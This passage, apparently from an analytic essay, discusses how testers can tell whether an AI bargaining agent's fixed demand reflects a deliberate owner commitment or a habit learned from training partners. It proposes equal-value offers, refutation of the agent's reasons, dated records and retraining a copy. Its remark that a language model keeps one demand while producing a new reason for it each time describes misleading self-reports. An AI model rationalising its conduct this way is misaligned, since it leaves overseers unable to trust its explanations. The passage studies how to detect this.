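Some of the evidence in the case could be used to test an agent, for example by offering it a change that leaves it no worse off. Suppose an agent asks for a package worth 60 to it, and the counterpart proposes another that is also worth 60 to the agent but worth more to the counterpart. An agent committed to getting 60 can accept, so one that keeps repeating the original package is attached to its wording or parts rather than its value.

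The tester can also use new facts to refute each reason the agent gives for its demand. If the agent keeps the same demand but gives a different reason each time, it is probably producing reasons to fit the demand. The agent's reasons are weaker evidence than the demand itself, since a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything.

### When a commitment and a habit look the same

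All of these tests can fail if the agent's commitment came before them. Suppose an owner trains an agent never to accept less than 60, removes every means of overriding this and tells all its trading partners. The agent asks for 60 even when the talks are private, when delay is expensive and when the owner's original reason no longer applies. It gives the same answers as the habitual agent in every row of the table.

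This objection is correct about behaviour. If two agents act identically in every situation, no test of their actions can separate them, and an effective commitment is supposed to withstand the kinds of pressure that a tester applies. Schelling wrote that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using such a tactic logically, intuitively or inadvertently. He also thought a sophisticated negotiator might struggle to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate one, so an owner who wants a credible commitment has a reason to make the agent truly obstinate.

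Evidence about the demand's origin can still distinguish principled firmness from learned obstinacy. The most useful evidence is a dated record, made before the negotiations, that shows someone chose the demand and gave a reason for it. General Electric's policy had such a history, going back to the strike of 1946. A rationale written after a tester has complained is much weaker evidence.

The record should also show that counterparts could learn of the commitment, because an owner who never told them gained no bargaining advantage from it. It should show which situations the owner had in mind, too. A decision to insist on 60 when the agent had no fallback doesn't explain why the agent still asks for 60 when it could leave for 70.

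A party with real grounds for its demand can often produce them. Ekmekci and Zhang (2021), in *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, model negotiators who can threaten to take a dispute to court. Some have verifiable evidence for their demands, while others are bluffing. Evidence takes time to collect, so not going to court at first is only a weak sign of bluffing. But if bluffers are less likely to go to court than parties with evidence, a demand becomes less credible the longer a party waits. Similarly, an owner who says their agent has a mandate should be able to show it within a reasonable time.

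If training records show that the responsiveness ratio fell while the training counterpart was accepting 60 increasingly often, and that the agent's fallback never varied, the demand is more likely a habit. The tester can also retrain a copy of the agent against counterparts that usually accept 50 but refuse 60. If the copy learns to ask for 50, the original's demand probably came from its training partners. If a rule in the owner's training objective produced the demand, the copy should still ask for 60, even though it now closes few deals.

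A demand's origin doesn't settle whether the owner should keep it, because a deliberate commitment can outlast its purpose and an accidental habit can be profitable. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues found in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* that a rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models. An owner who discovers that its agent has such a habit may decide to keep it for use against those models. The owner then has a reason for the firmness, but has to notice when that reason no longer applies, because the agent will keep asking for 60 regardless.
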